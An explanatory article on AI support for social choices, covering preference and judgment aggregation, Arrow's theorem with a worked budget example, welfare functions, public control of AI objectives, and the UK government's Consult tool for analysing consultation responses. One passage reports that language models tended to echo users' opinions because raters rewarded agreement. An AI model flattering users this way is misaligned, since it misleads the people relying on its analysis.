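# Using AI to support policy makers' social choices

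## What it means to support a social choice with AI

A social choice is one decision for a group whose members have different preferences or opinions. For example, a parliament makes a social choice when it sets income tax, and a town council makes one when it divides a welfare budget. The result applies to everybody, including those who wanted something else. The field that studies these decisions is also called social choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models for turning individual inputs, such as votes or levels of welfare, into a collective output. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the twentieth century.

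Researchers and some governments now use AI systems in this work to sort what the public writes, draft compromises, test tax rates in simulations and answer officials' questions. How much the systems can help depends on the kind of question, and a single policy decision usually involves two kinds.

### What people want and what a policy would do

A town council might have to decide whether to lower the speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 miles an hour. Residents disagree about what they want. Some would accept longer drives in return for quieter streets and others would not, and no measurement could show that either side is wrong. They also disagree about how many injuries the lower limit would prevent, how many minutes it would add to a commute, and whether drivers would obey it. These questions have correct answers, though nobody on the council knows them yet.

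Preference aggregation means combining what different people want into one ranking or choice. Judgment aggregation means combining different people's opinions on a question that has a correct answer. (The technical literature uses the second term more widely. List, in an introductory review, applies it to any group that has to reach collective judgments, from multi-member courts to company boards, and points out that majority voting can leave such a group with inconsistent views once the problem becomes complicated enough.)

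People confuse questions of fact with questions about what people want partly because a majority vote can be used for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three formal arguments for majority rule. One is that the procedure treats all voters and all options alike. The other two concern results. When the vote is about a fact, the majority tends, under certain assumptions, to be right. When it is about what people want, there is no correct answer to find, and the argument for majority rule is that it leaves the fewest people on the losing side. These two arguments support different ways of weighting votes when voters differ in what they know or have at stake. A council estimating the number of injuries on a street would sensibly give a traffic engineer's estimate more weight than a passer-by's. But the engineer's view on whether quiet is worth the extra minutes of travel should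 count no more than anyone else's, and if anyone's view should count for more, it is that of the families who live on the street. The encyclopedia reports that Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved a version of this in 2010, showing that total benefit is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose.

A "no" vote also does not show whether the voter dislikes what the policy aims to do or expects it to fail. One resident may want safer streets but vote against the speed limit because she expects drivers to ignore the signs. Good evidence that drivers would obey them could change her vote, but it would not change the vote of her neighbour, who likes to drive fast.

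Preferences are hard to combine even when everyone states them clearly. Arrow proved that no method of merging rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of conditions that seem reasonable. Economists often work instead with a social welfare function, a formula that scores each possible outcome for society based on how well each person fares, though Arrow himself used the term for a method of combining rankings. Which formula to use is itself a matter of preference. For example, one formula adds up everyone's income, and another counts a pound for a poor household as more than a pound for a rich one.

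### From the wisdom of crowds to hybrid groups

Collective wisdom is the claim that a group, under stated conditions, judges better than its typical or even its best member. Condorcet first made this claim precise in 1785. According to his jury theorem, the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror if each juror is right more often than not and they err independently.

Francis Galton, the English statistician, gave the best-known example in 1907. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton borrowed the cards, discarded 13 unusable ones and ranked the remaining 787. He took the middle guess as the voice of the people, because a majority would reject any other as too high or too low, and found it within one per cent of the true weight. He thought this reflected fairly well on democratic judgment.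 *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used the archive to correct some slips in the published figures. The middle guess was 1,208 pounds, while the ox's weight and the average of all the guesses were both 1,197.

A perfect estimate in a single contest is partly luck, and the conditions were favorable. Galton noted that the fee kept out jokers, the prize made people try, the crowd included butchers and farmers who knew cattle, and passion didn't bias the guesses. A public argument about speed limits has few of these advantages.

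The idea that many people together judge well has developed into a position in political philosophy called epistemic democracy, which holds that democracy is justified partly by the quality of its decisions, and not only by its fairness. Some of its defenders also hope that democratic procedures will identify what is morally right. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), which examines proposals to let the public decide how AI systems should behave, grants that democratic procedures can do this under certain assumptions, but argues that proponents must show that those assumptions hold in the case at hand. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can accept Galton's finding about the weight of an ox and still reject this hope.

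Independence is the assumption that fails most easily. Correlated errors are mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same questions. If a thousand residents all take their view of the speed limit from the same two newspaper columns, the council has roughly two independent opinions, although it appears to have a thousand.

Here, a hybrid group is one in which both humans and AI systems contribute judgments to one decision. *Hybrid Intelligence* (2021) contrasts groups that combine the complementary strengths of humans and machines with the older idea of large numbers of similar individuals acting together. In the EU-funded HACID project, human experts and AI systems propose solutions independently and software then combines them, according to CORDIS's *Hybrid collective intelligence*. The project worked on medical diagnosis and climate services. Its coordinator claims that in diagnosis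 the mixed teams outperformed both the humans and the AI alone, but he names policymaking only as a field for later work. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which uses the phrase "the wisdom of hybrid crowds", also takes its data from diagnosis, as well as from the detection of faked images and recordings, geopolitical forecasting and the prediction of rearrests. These are all questions with correct answers rather than social choices, although a social choice may depend on answers of the same kind.

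*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) warns that adding AI to a group does not necessarily make it more diverse. If every member of the council consults the same model, the group may well become less diverse. The paper also treats it as an open question whether groups of humans and AI can do better than either alone.

The extension to machines also assumes that a machine can hold a judgment. This assumption matters little for facts, because if a model forecasts that the lower limit would prevent ten injuries a year, the council can later compare the forecast with the record without deciding whether the model has beliefs. The assumption is more contentious for preferences. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that only humans create and uphold values, because they are beings for whom outcomes matter. Anyone who thinks that some AI system,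 now or later, could fare well or badly has grounds to reject that conclusion for that system, and philosophers have not settled the question. The uses of AI that policy makers are likely to meet do not depend on the answer, since none of them involves a machine's claim to a share of the outcome.

### The roles that AI can take

Most AI support for social choices relies on two kinds of technology. One is the language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions and writes prose. It first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Its developers then shape how it responds, often by having people rate its answers. This second stage can bias the model. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) described how models of that period tended to echo the user's opinions because raters had rewarded agreement.

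Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The system takes an action in a game or simulation, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well, over a great many rounds. In a simulated town, it might try thousands of combinations of speed limits and fines. The reward is the system's only measure of success, so if the designer counts injuries and travel time but forgets noise, the finished policy will not take noise into account.

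With these tools, researchers have proposed or built systems for a range of jobs:

- A summariser of public input condenses what many people have written into a short account of their positions and where they divide. An older tool, Pol.is, has participants vote on one another's short statements and groups those who vote alike. Language models can start from ordinary prose.
- A mediator drafts a statement that people on opposing sides might accept. It can also suggest calmer wording in the middle of an argument.
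- An AI representative predicts or casts the vote of a particular person or group. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, include the delegation of votes among the uses their handbook covers, alongside help with eliciting preferences and designing voting rules.
- An AI planner sets a policy, such as tax rates, in a simulation or game so as to raise a chosen score. It typically learns by reinforcement.
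- An AI adviser is a language model that a policy maker asks for analysis or recommendations. Filgueiras (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, gives the example of a customised version of ChatGPT that promises to break down draft legislation, interpret data and find policies from elsewhere that a government could adapt.
- A fellow judge answers a factual question on its own, and a rule fixed in advance combines its answer with those of the human members.

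An adviser and a fellow judge may run on the same model and give the same forecast of injuries. An official who reads the adviser's forecast before forming a view will probably end up closer to it, so the two opinions are no longer independent. When the model is a fellow judge, the rule combines its forecast with answers that people wrote down before they saw it.

Advisers can also move from facts to wants without their users noticing. Answering "How many injuries would the limit prevent?" takes a judgment about facts, but answering "Should we adopt it?" also requires weighing injuries against minutes. When a model answers the second question, it is unclear whose weights it has used.

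### Informing, recommending and deciding

In any of these roles, an AI system can inform, recommend or decide, in increasing order of force. It informs when it supplies facts, forecasts or summaries and leaves the options open. It recommends when it names an option that a person with authority may refuse. It decides when its output takes effect without such a person's approval. For the speed limit, a system could inform by summarizing residents' letters, recommend by proposing 20 miles an hour on eleven named streets, or decide by changing the signs without approval.

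Most of the academic proposals give AI a role well short of making the decision. Revel and Pénigaud want AI summaries of public opinion to guide citizens and politicians, but they oppose making the summaries binding, mainly because voters could not see how the AI had counted them or hold it to account. People also stayed in charge in a New Jersey project. According to the Citizens Foundation (2025), a group that promotes such tools, subject experts reviewed the AI outputs at each stage, a working group cut roughly 2,500 policy proposals to 40, and a state task force chose which of those to recommend to the state's leaders.

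In practice, the boundaries are not strict. Whoever writes the summary determines which complaints the council hears about, and discarding 2,460 proposals has considerable influence even though nobody would call that step a decision. Recommendations can also start to work like instructions. Filgueiras describes how predictive policing systems give officers a script for action, although the officers remain formally free to depart from it. Researchers call the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny automation bias. An official who signs every recommendation without reading it has handed over the decision, even if the rules say the official makes it.

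### Why officials want help, and what critics fear

The case for using AI in policymaking starts from the limits of people in government. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching a handful of men in Downing Street produce a policy overnight, over pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning. Her costlier example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry paid private companies by results, but reoffending data takes two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a single company. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Gilbert blames haste, groupthink and a failure to read the evidence.

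An AI that could read large amounts of evidence would be useful in such an office, but her example also shows the limits of that help. Probation staff objected to the reform, and a parliamentary committee warned the ministry in 2016 that the payment model could not work. An AI that gave the same warning sooner would have helped only if somebody with power had a reason to listen.

Others point to scale. Citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public meets to debate an issue, reach few people, and Revel and Pénigaud note that typically only 8 to 13 per cent of those invited agree to come. An online process that uses AI to read free-text responses could include far more people. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) connects wider participation to distrust of government, citing a survey in which fewer than 40 per cent of respondents agreed that the government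 has a positive impact on people like them. The remaining attraction is speed. Filgueiras expects it to change what policy advice is, because officials now face more information than their traditional advisers can work through.

Critics see several dangers in using AI to support social choices. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) warns that premature consensus can silence disagreement and weaken legitimacy, which gives people, including those who lose, reason to accept a decision. (Surveys can measure only perceived legitimacy, which is whether people feel they have such a reason.) Summerfield and colleagues include reduced human accountability and the marginalising of minorities among these dangers. AI-supported decisions are also open to strategic misreporting, an older problem from voting in which people state a false preference to get a better result from the procedure. For example,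 a resident who learns that the council's software gives weight to strong feeling has an incentive to write an angrier letter.

The most far-reaching objection concerns the score that an AI planner optimises. Pournaras and colleagues observe that there is no established science for choosing which goal a society should optimise. They also report doubts about whether a single number can represent a society's aims, since data-driven methods tend to neglect things that people value but rarely measure, such as friendship and solidarity. More computing power does not resolve this difficulty. Before an AI planner can look for the best speed limit, someone has to define "best" and decide whose quiet, safety and time to count.

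## Choosing the aim and deciding whose preferences count

Suppose a city can fund one new welfare programme. The options are rent support, job training and home care for older people, and 100 citizens have ranked them. An AI system could count the rankings, forecast what each programme would achieve and find the winner under any voting rule almost instantly. But somebody has to choose the rule first, and with these rankings the winner depends on which rule they choose.

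| Citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Rent support | Training | Home care |
| 35 | Training | Home care | Rent support |
| 25 | Home care | Rent support | Training |

The obvious method is to compare the programmes two at a time. Rent support beats training by 65 votes to 35, and training beats home care by 75 to 25, but home care beats rent support by 60 to 40. Whichever programme the city picks, most citizens would prefer one of the others. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It means that the order of the votes can decide the outcome, which gives a lot of power to whoever sets the agenda. If the city votes on two of the programmes and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. For example, home care wins if the first vote is between rent support and training.

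Two common rules avoid the circle but produce different winners. Plurality voting counts only first choices, and rent support wins with 40 votes. The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Training wins with 110 points, ahead of rent support with 105 and home care with 85.

Citizens could reasonably complain about either result. Sixty of them would rather have home care than the rent support that plurality voting gives them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a starker case, in which an option wins with 34 per cent of first choices although the other 66 per cent put it last. The Borda result depends on home care being on the list. If the only home care provider pulled out, nobody would have changed their mind about the other two programmes, yet rent support would now beat training by 65 to 35. (The Borda count can also reward people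 who misstate their rankings.)

### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Because of Arrow's theorem, no cleverer rule could avoid all these troubles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings people submit.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
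- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

When there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five. The theorem covers every possible procedure, including any that a machine might discover.

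The budget example contains the core of a standard proof. Say that some citizens "prevail" on a pair of options if the group ranking matches their preference even when everyone else disagrees. Suppose the 75 who prefer training to home care prevail, so training ranks above home care. If rent support ranks above home care, the 40 have prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers home care to rent support. If rent support ranks level with home care or lower, it is below training, and the 35 have prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers rent support to training. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed, and independence means the same people must prevail on that pair whatever anyone thinks of the third option.

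We next show that a group that prevails on one pair of options prevails on every pair. Suppose the 40 prevail on rent support over home care, and everyone in the city prefers home care to training. Then rent support ranks above home care, and home care ranks above training by weak Pareto, so rent support ranks above training, however the other 60 compare those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. All 100 citizens prevail when they agree, and whenever a group that prevails is split in two, one of the parts also prevails. Repeated splitting therefore leaves a single person who prevails on every pair and is a dictator.

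Arrow described his conditions as value judgments and accepted that a procedure need not always meet every one. The political scientist William Riker concluded, more bleakly, that democracy understood as government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Others have looked for a condition to give up.

A city can drop unrestricted domain if it has reason to expect preferences of a certain shape. If the question is how much to spend on rent support, each resident probably has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with such "single-peaked" preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting never produces a cycle and the median voter's favourite wins. The three programmes can't be placed on a line like this, because the one in the middle could not be anyone's last choice, and each of them is last for somebody.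 Discussion may bring people's preferences closer to this shape by getting them to agree on what the argument is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments that recorded preferences before and after group deliberation are consistent with that idea, but it needs more testing.

Dropping the social ordering requirement helps less. The city could use a rule that ranks one programme above another only when everyone agrees, but no pair has unanimous support here, so the rule would rank nothing. A milder relaxation requires strict rankings, but not ties, to carry over from one pair to the next. Allan Gibbard showed that this gives every member of some group a veto.

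Few people want to drop weak Pareto. Without it, a council could adopt a fixed ranking from an AI system regardless of what its citizens said, satisfy the other four conditions, and still reject something everybody wanted. The one good argument against the condition is that people can agree because they are mistaken. For example, two men may both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting because each overestimates his chance of winning.

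Plurality voting and the Borda count give up independence, as do almost all familiar voting methods for three or more options. Gerry Mackie thinks the independence condition excludes relevant information. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would have required the ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Iain McLean defends the condition, arguing that voting methods without it are easy to manipulate. Giving up non-dictatorship would let the mayor's ranking decide, which is simple but defeats the purpose of asking anyone else.

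The remaining way out is to keep all five conditions and collect more information than rankings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call this the most promising escape. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what rankings leave out. Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and someone proposes to take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If their fortunes were swapped, Paul would still be in favour and Peter against, but the poor man would be paying the rich one. Anyone who sees only the two rankings cannot tell the cases apart.

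### Scoring outcomes with a welfare function

Suppose a city wants to score two policies with a social welfare function. Policy A would leave three people with incomes of 10, 50 and 90, and policy B would leave them with 30, 45 and 60. For now, this example uses income as the measure of welfare.

| Welfare function | Policy A | Policy B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of incomes | 150 | 135 | A |
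| Income of the worst-off person | 10 | 30 | B |
| Equality times productivity | 70 | 105 | B |

The sum is the utilitarian formula when the numbers stand for utility. It doesn't depend on who gets the money, so a policy that moved 20 from the poorest person to the richest would leave it unchanged. Using only the worst-off person's position is a version of a principle from the philosopher John Rawls. Its weakness is that another penny for that person would outweigh any gain for everybody else, however large.

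Researchers scored the AI Economist, a system that sets taxes in a simulated economy, by multiplying equality by productivity. Productivity is total income. Equality is 1 − Gini × N/(N−1), where N is the number of people and the Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality that equals 0 when everyone has the same. The factor N/(N−1) makes equality 0 when one person has everything. Policy A has a Gini of 0.356, an equality of 0.467 and a total income of 150, so it scores 70. Policy B has a Gini of 0.148, an equality of 0.778 and a total income of 135, so it scores 105.

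Using this score means making a strong judgement about who matters, although it looks like a neutral compromise. With three people, the score equals twice the lowest income plus the middle one (for policy A, 20 + 50 = 70). In a group of any size, an extra pound for the richest person adds nothing to the score. A minister who would object to this as a stated policy might well accept it inside a formula.

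Prioritarian functions fall between the sum and the minimum. They give extra weight to gains for people who have less, for example by raising each person's welfare to a power between 0 and 1 before adding. Policy B scores higher with a power of 0.5 (19.9 to 19.7), but policy A scores higher with a power of 0.6 (29.3 to 29.2). Calculating these scores more precisely would not help anyone decide which power to use.

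Policy makers can see what is at stake more easily if they think in weights. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, recommends asking how much an extra euro for one person should count relative to an extra euro for another. For example, suppose that moving from policy A to policy B gives the poorest of three people 20 euros and costs the other two 5 and 30 euros. If those two have equal weight, B is better whenever a euro for the poorest person counts for more than 1.75 times a euro for either of them. An official can argue about that number in public. One can also ask which weights would justify what a government has already done. Kasy interprets those weights as a measure of whose interests have power.

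A council can check whether the choice of formula matters by running one set of forecasts through several formulas. If the same policy ranks first each time, the council can postpone debating the formulas. If different policies rank first, the council is choosing between values, and it needs to discuss them before anyone presents the result as the output of a model.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

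The table measures everyone in the same units of income, but a pound probably does more good for a poor tenant than for a rich landlord. Economists call this good utility. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, and the result does depend on the units chosen. If each unit of income is worth three times as much to the poorest person as to the others, the sum for policy A becomes 170 and the sum for policy B becomes 195, so the ranking flips although no income has changed.

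The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that people make such comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in another person's place with that person's tastes. He concluded that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a society would choose the society with the highest average utility, which for a fixed population also has the highest total. Choosing this way doesn't always favor the rich. If utility rises with the square root of income, for example, Harsanyi's chooser would take policy B. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people who didn't know their future place in society would protect the worst-off.

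The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen worked out in 1970 which comparisons each formula needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using the minimum requires comparing people's levels of welfare to identify who is worst off, while using the sum requires comparing their gains and losses. Counting the people below a poverty line requires only knowing which side of the line each person is on, but the result depends heavily on where the line is set. With the line at 20, policy A leaves one person poor and policy B leaves none, but with the line at 48, A still leaves one person poor and B leaves two.

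Sen also proved that measuring how strongly each person feels does not avoid Arrow's impossibility unless the measurements share a scale. A city that asks residents to rate each programme from 0 to 10 therefore still faces the problem if one resident's 8 expresses the same strength of feeling as another's 5. But the comparisons between people need not be exact, and Sen argued that partial ones are often enough. For example, if officials think a pound does the poorest person between three and ten times as much good as it does the others, policy B wins at every value in that range.

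Harsanyi took his utilities from how people choose between gambles, but Sen doubted that such choices show how well off anyone is. Satisfied desires are a poor measure too, because people adapt to what they can get. By that measure, someone satisfied by cheap food is as well off as someone satisfied only by caviar. Sen preferred to look at capabilities, the things a person is able to do and be given the legal, economic and social obstacles they face. Rawls proposed a list of resources such as rights, health and income. Capabilities and resources are both easier to compare across people than feelings, but somebody has to decide which ones to include.

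### Whose welfare, and which of their preferences

Every formula so far has taken the list of people as given. Kasy asks, without answering, whether that list should include only citizens or everyone living in the territory, and whether it should also include people in other countries, future generations and animals. The answers can change the result as much as the choice of formula does. Suppose the city also polled 30 residents without citizenship, and all of them ranked rent support first, home care second and training third. Rent support would then beat home care by 70 to 60 and training by 95 to 35, and the circle would disappear.

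A further difficulty is that a policy on housing or childcare may affect how many people exist in the future. A world of 100 people who each have a welfare of 10 has a total of 1,000. A world of 10,000 people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.2 each, has a total of 2,000, so it ranks higher by total welfare. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Economists have constructed formulas that avoid it, but a city that tells an AI system to maximise total welfare is not using one of them.

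Some people are left out even though nobody decided to exclude them. Kasy gives the example of a bank that has repayment records only for people it has lent to. Similarly, if the city builds its model of a training programme from the records of past trainees, it learns little about residents who never applied, and they may be the people with most to gain. The city could then mistake an average over past trainees for an average over all residents.

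Even for people on the list, it isn't obvious which of their preferences to use. Suppose the 35 citizens who put rent support last did so because they expected landlords to raise rents by the full amount of the subsidy. If good evidence persuaded 11 of them otherwise, and they moved rent support up to second place, it would beat home care by 51 to 49 and win the Borda count with 116 points to 110 for training. All the rules would then choose rent support, even though nobody's values had changed.

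This is a strong reason to inform people before asking them, but a weaker reason to correct their answers afterwards. An official who may replace people's answers with what they would have said if they understood can dismiss almost any opposition as ignorance. Showing residents the evidence and letting them rank the programmes again leaves the judgment to them, though it takes time and the result still depends on who selects the evidence.

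Sen identified another problem, which concerns preferences about other people's lives. Suppose a resident wants the city to refuse home care to a neighbour because he dislikes how she lives. A planner who adds up all preferences would count this preference too. Sen proved that respecting every unanimous preference can conflict with giving even two people the final say over one private matter each. A city that cares about rights may therefore have to rule out some uses of its scoring formula in advance.

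### Accuracy is also a choice of aim

A department that trains a predictive model also chooses an aim, often without discussing it. The usual aim is accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that accuracy is itself a welfare function, one that assumes everyone benefits equally from a correct prediction about them and gives everyone the same weight. A model that is right about 90 of 100 tenants scores higher on accuracy than one that is right about 85, even if the first model's 10 errors make families lose their homes and the second model's 15 errors leave people with an hour of paperwork.

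The main example is a school with money to help some students pass an exam they need to graduate. The school trains a model on data from earlier participants to predict which students the help would benefit, and gives places to those with the best predictions. This raises the number of successes but ignores who gets the help and how much passing would matter to each student. Some of those selected may not take part, which leaves places empty. Other students may learn to look like promising candidates.

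Rosenfeld and Xu would instead score a policy by taking a weighted average of each person's benefit. A "social planner", such as a government or a regulator, chooses the weights. Machine learning should then let planners see a range of efficient policies and pick one, rather than build the engineers' own values into the system. Many researchers would try to solve the problem by adding a fairness constraint, but Kasy points out that a model that predicted perfectly would automatically satisfy several standard definitions of fairness, however unequal the results.

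Rosenfeld and Xu argue that better data and better models will not solve these problems, because scarcity will remain. Even a perfect prediction of who would benefit from 500 training places would not determine which 500 people should get them. One proposal is to keep prediction separate from policy, with engineers making accurate forecasts and elected officials applying the weights. Rosenfeld and Xu think this will not be enough, but the case for it is stronger than they allow, because a council could change its weights after an election without retraining any models. The separation fails when the forecasts cover the wrong outcomes, or when their errors fall mostly on the people to whom the council gives the most weight.

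Rosenfeld and Xu also concede that welfare is subjective and hard to measure, and that comparing utility between people remains controversial. Their paper argues for a position but doesn't test it. They report that most work in the area still combines real data with simulated behaviour, so there is little evidence yet that training for welfare leaves actual people better off.

### Who should control the objective

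Leaving the weights to a planner raises the question of who the planner is. Kasy, an economist, argues that the public should control the objectives of AI systems. An AI system maximises one measurable objective, but the people it affects want different things, so almost any objective creates winners and losers. Companies that exist to make a profit can't be expected to weigh those gains and losses in the public's interest. He adds that people have a claim to govern what shapes their lives, whatever the results.

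One of Kasy's examples is software that matches unemployed people to jobs. An employment agency might score it by the share of proposed matches that end in employment, and penalise people who refuse an offer. Kasy argues that people would then probably end up in jobs below their qualifications, and wages would fall. The software would be doing what the agency asked, and a more powerful version would do it more thoroughly. He concludes that where important outcomes cannot be measured, it may be right not to use a powerful optimiser at all.

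Kasy thinks that giving each person ownership of their own data would not be enough. Suppose patients sell health records to an insurer under strong privacy protection. Each seller gains from the payment, but the insurer learns which traits predict disease and raises premiums for everyone who has them. No individual could have prevented that by refusing to sell, so Kasy wants collective decisions about data as well as about objectives.

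Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's later book *The Means of Prediction*, sides with Kasy against the common objection that AI is too complicated for the public to govern, arguing that people can vote on who has right of way at a crossing without being automotive engineers. Tao (2026), in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, is less convinced, because knowing what a system should maximise is not always enough to know what it does. For example, a neural network trained to predict exam results may rely on hidden proxies that nobody voted for. There is still a good case for public control of the objective, but specialists are also needed to check whether the system is following it.

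The political objections are harder to answer. Autor expects some eye-rolling at appeals to representative democracy, given the state of Western democracies, and notes that Kasy doesn't fully settle whether his argument is about AI or about corporate power in general. Kasy's book looks beyond elections to panels of citizens chosen by lot and to liquid democracy, in which people can vote on each issue or delegate their vote and take it back at any time. Tao observes that the book has no detailed plan for institutions. He also fears that AI systems that produce persuasive text and personalised misinformation could weaken the public that is supposed to control them.

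Under democratic control, majorities can also form a cycle when citizens vote on three welfare functions, just as they did for the three programmes in the budget. Kasy would give control especially to people whom the decisions affect in important ways, but somebody has to decide who those people are before the vote, and anyone excluded will have had no say in that decision.

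## Collecting and summarising what people want

Once a government has decided whose preferences count, it has to find out what those people want, usually by holding a public consultation and reading the replies. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and that some draw more than 100,000 responses. By one estimate, analysing 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months.

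That estimate appears in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung helped to fund. The study sorts 50 cases from 22 countries into nine uses of AI. The three most common were analysing large amounts of text, answering participants' questions through chatbots, and translation. Because the researchers found their cases through desk research, the OECD warns against generalising from them. Most governments in the study were running pilots or one-off projects. The OECD also thinks AI cannot fix the weak link between consultations and decisions. In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people expected their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

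### How comments become counts

Imagine that a town council has asked residents about a 20 mile-an-hour speed limit and received 1,000 replies. Turning them into something a councillor can use takes seven steps:

1. Collect: gather the replies from the website, email and post, and record who sent each one.
2. Clean: remove blanks, spam and accidental duplicates, and mark template letters.
3. Extract themes: list the points that recur, such as "children's safety" or "longer journeys".
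4. Assign: give each reply every theme it mentions, or a label such as "other" or "no reason given".
5. Count: add up the replies under each theme.
6. Check: have people read some or all of the replies and correct the labels.
7. Report: publish the counts, with examples and a description of who replied.

Whoever writes the list of themes has the most influence, because the council cannot count a point that has no theme. A theme can also be too broad. "Concern about enforcement", for example, could cover both residents who expect the police to ignore speeding and those who expect too many fines. Officials know which distinctions matter for the decision, but they may also look for what they already expect. A model that drafts the list from the replies avoids that bias but can introduce others.

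The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, asked which outcome mattered most and offered a list that did not include public ownership. Of the 361 people who answered "other" and explained why, 19 per cent mentioned nationalisation, more than mentioned anything else.

The council must also decide what to count. Say that 600 of its 1,000 replies are copies of one letter about children's safety. Of the other 400, 120 mention safety and 200 mention longer journeys. Counting people puts safety ahead by 720 to 200, but counting distinct texts puts journeys ahead by 200 to 121. Signing a template letter takes less effort than writing one, but the signer may care just as much. The fairest solution is probably to publish both counts. (Counting distinct texts also fails if someone has a machine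 write thousands of different letters.)

Rare views usually disappear when somebody shortens the list of themes. A draft might have 60 themes, too many for a councillor to read, so an editor merges or drops the small ones. But the number of people who raise a point is a poor guide to how much it matters. For example, only three wheelchair users might explain that the proposed speed humps would block their route. The editor can keep the long list as an appendix with almost no extra work.

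### Consult in Scotland and on the water review

Consult, a tool built by the UK government's AI team, drafts a list of themes for each question from all the responses, whereas human analysts often work from a sample. Officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each response to themes on it.

The team first evaluated Consult on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. Six officials went through the responses with Consult's labels on screen and corrected the labels. They took a median of 23 seconds per response and left the labels unchanged for 60 per cent of responses.

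Makinson and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. This score combines precision, the share of the tool's labels that are right, with recall, the share of the right labels that the tool finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if a reviewer finds "safety" and "noise" in a response and the tool finds only "safety", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The evaluators averaged F1 over all responses that had themes.

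In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes 62 per cent of the time, so Consult came close to the level of agreement between people. But that evaluation used different material, and the Scottish officials saw Consult's labels before deciding, so they may have accepted some they would not have chosen themselves.

The evaluation concludes that the corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which it treats as what matters most for policy. Its own illustration, the consultation's second question, is less reassuring:

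| Theme | Consult's count | Count after review |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |

No theme moved more than one place in the ranking on this question, but the most common theme changed, so a minister who asked for the public's main reason would have received a different answer. On four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places.

Consult's most serious weakness was in flagging points that the list of themes did not cover. It used the label "other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "other", they removed "no reason given", so Consult had recorded no reason where a reader could see one. Some uses of "other" were mistakes or marked a negative tone. The reviewers later found that Consult's original long list had covered most of the missing points, which suggests that many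 were lost when the list was condensed and edited. They concluded that they should have changed the AI's themes less.

In 2025 the UK government said that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response, although they would still check the themes and the sorting through a dashboard. This would save a lot of time, but a dashboard organised by theme would make it hard to find points that don't fit any theme.

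The best-known use of Consult is the water review. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts took 22 hours to check the results. At the Scottish pace, they could have checked only about 3,400 responses in that time, so they cannot have checked each response individually.

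The government reports that Consult had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of experts, who scored 0.74 against each other. It also reports that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. The second comparison is biased towards Consult, because it could match either group when they disagreed. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and Consult's are still higher than the experts'.

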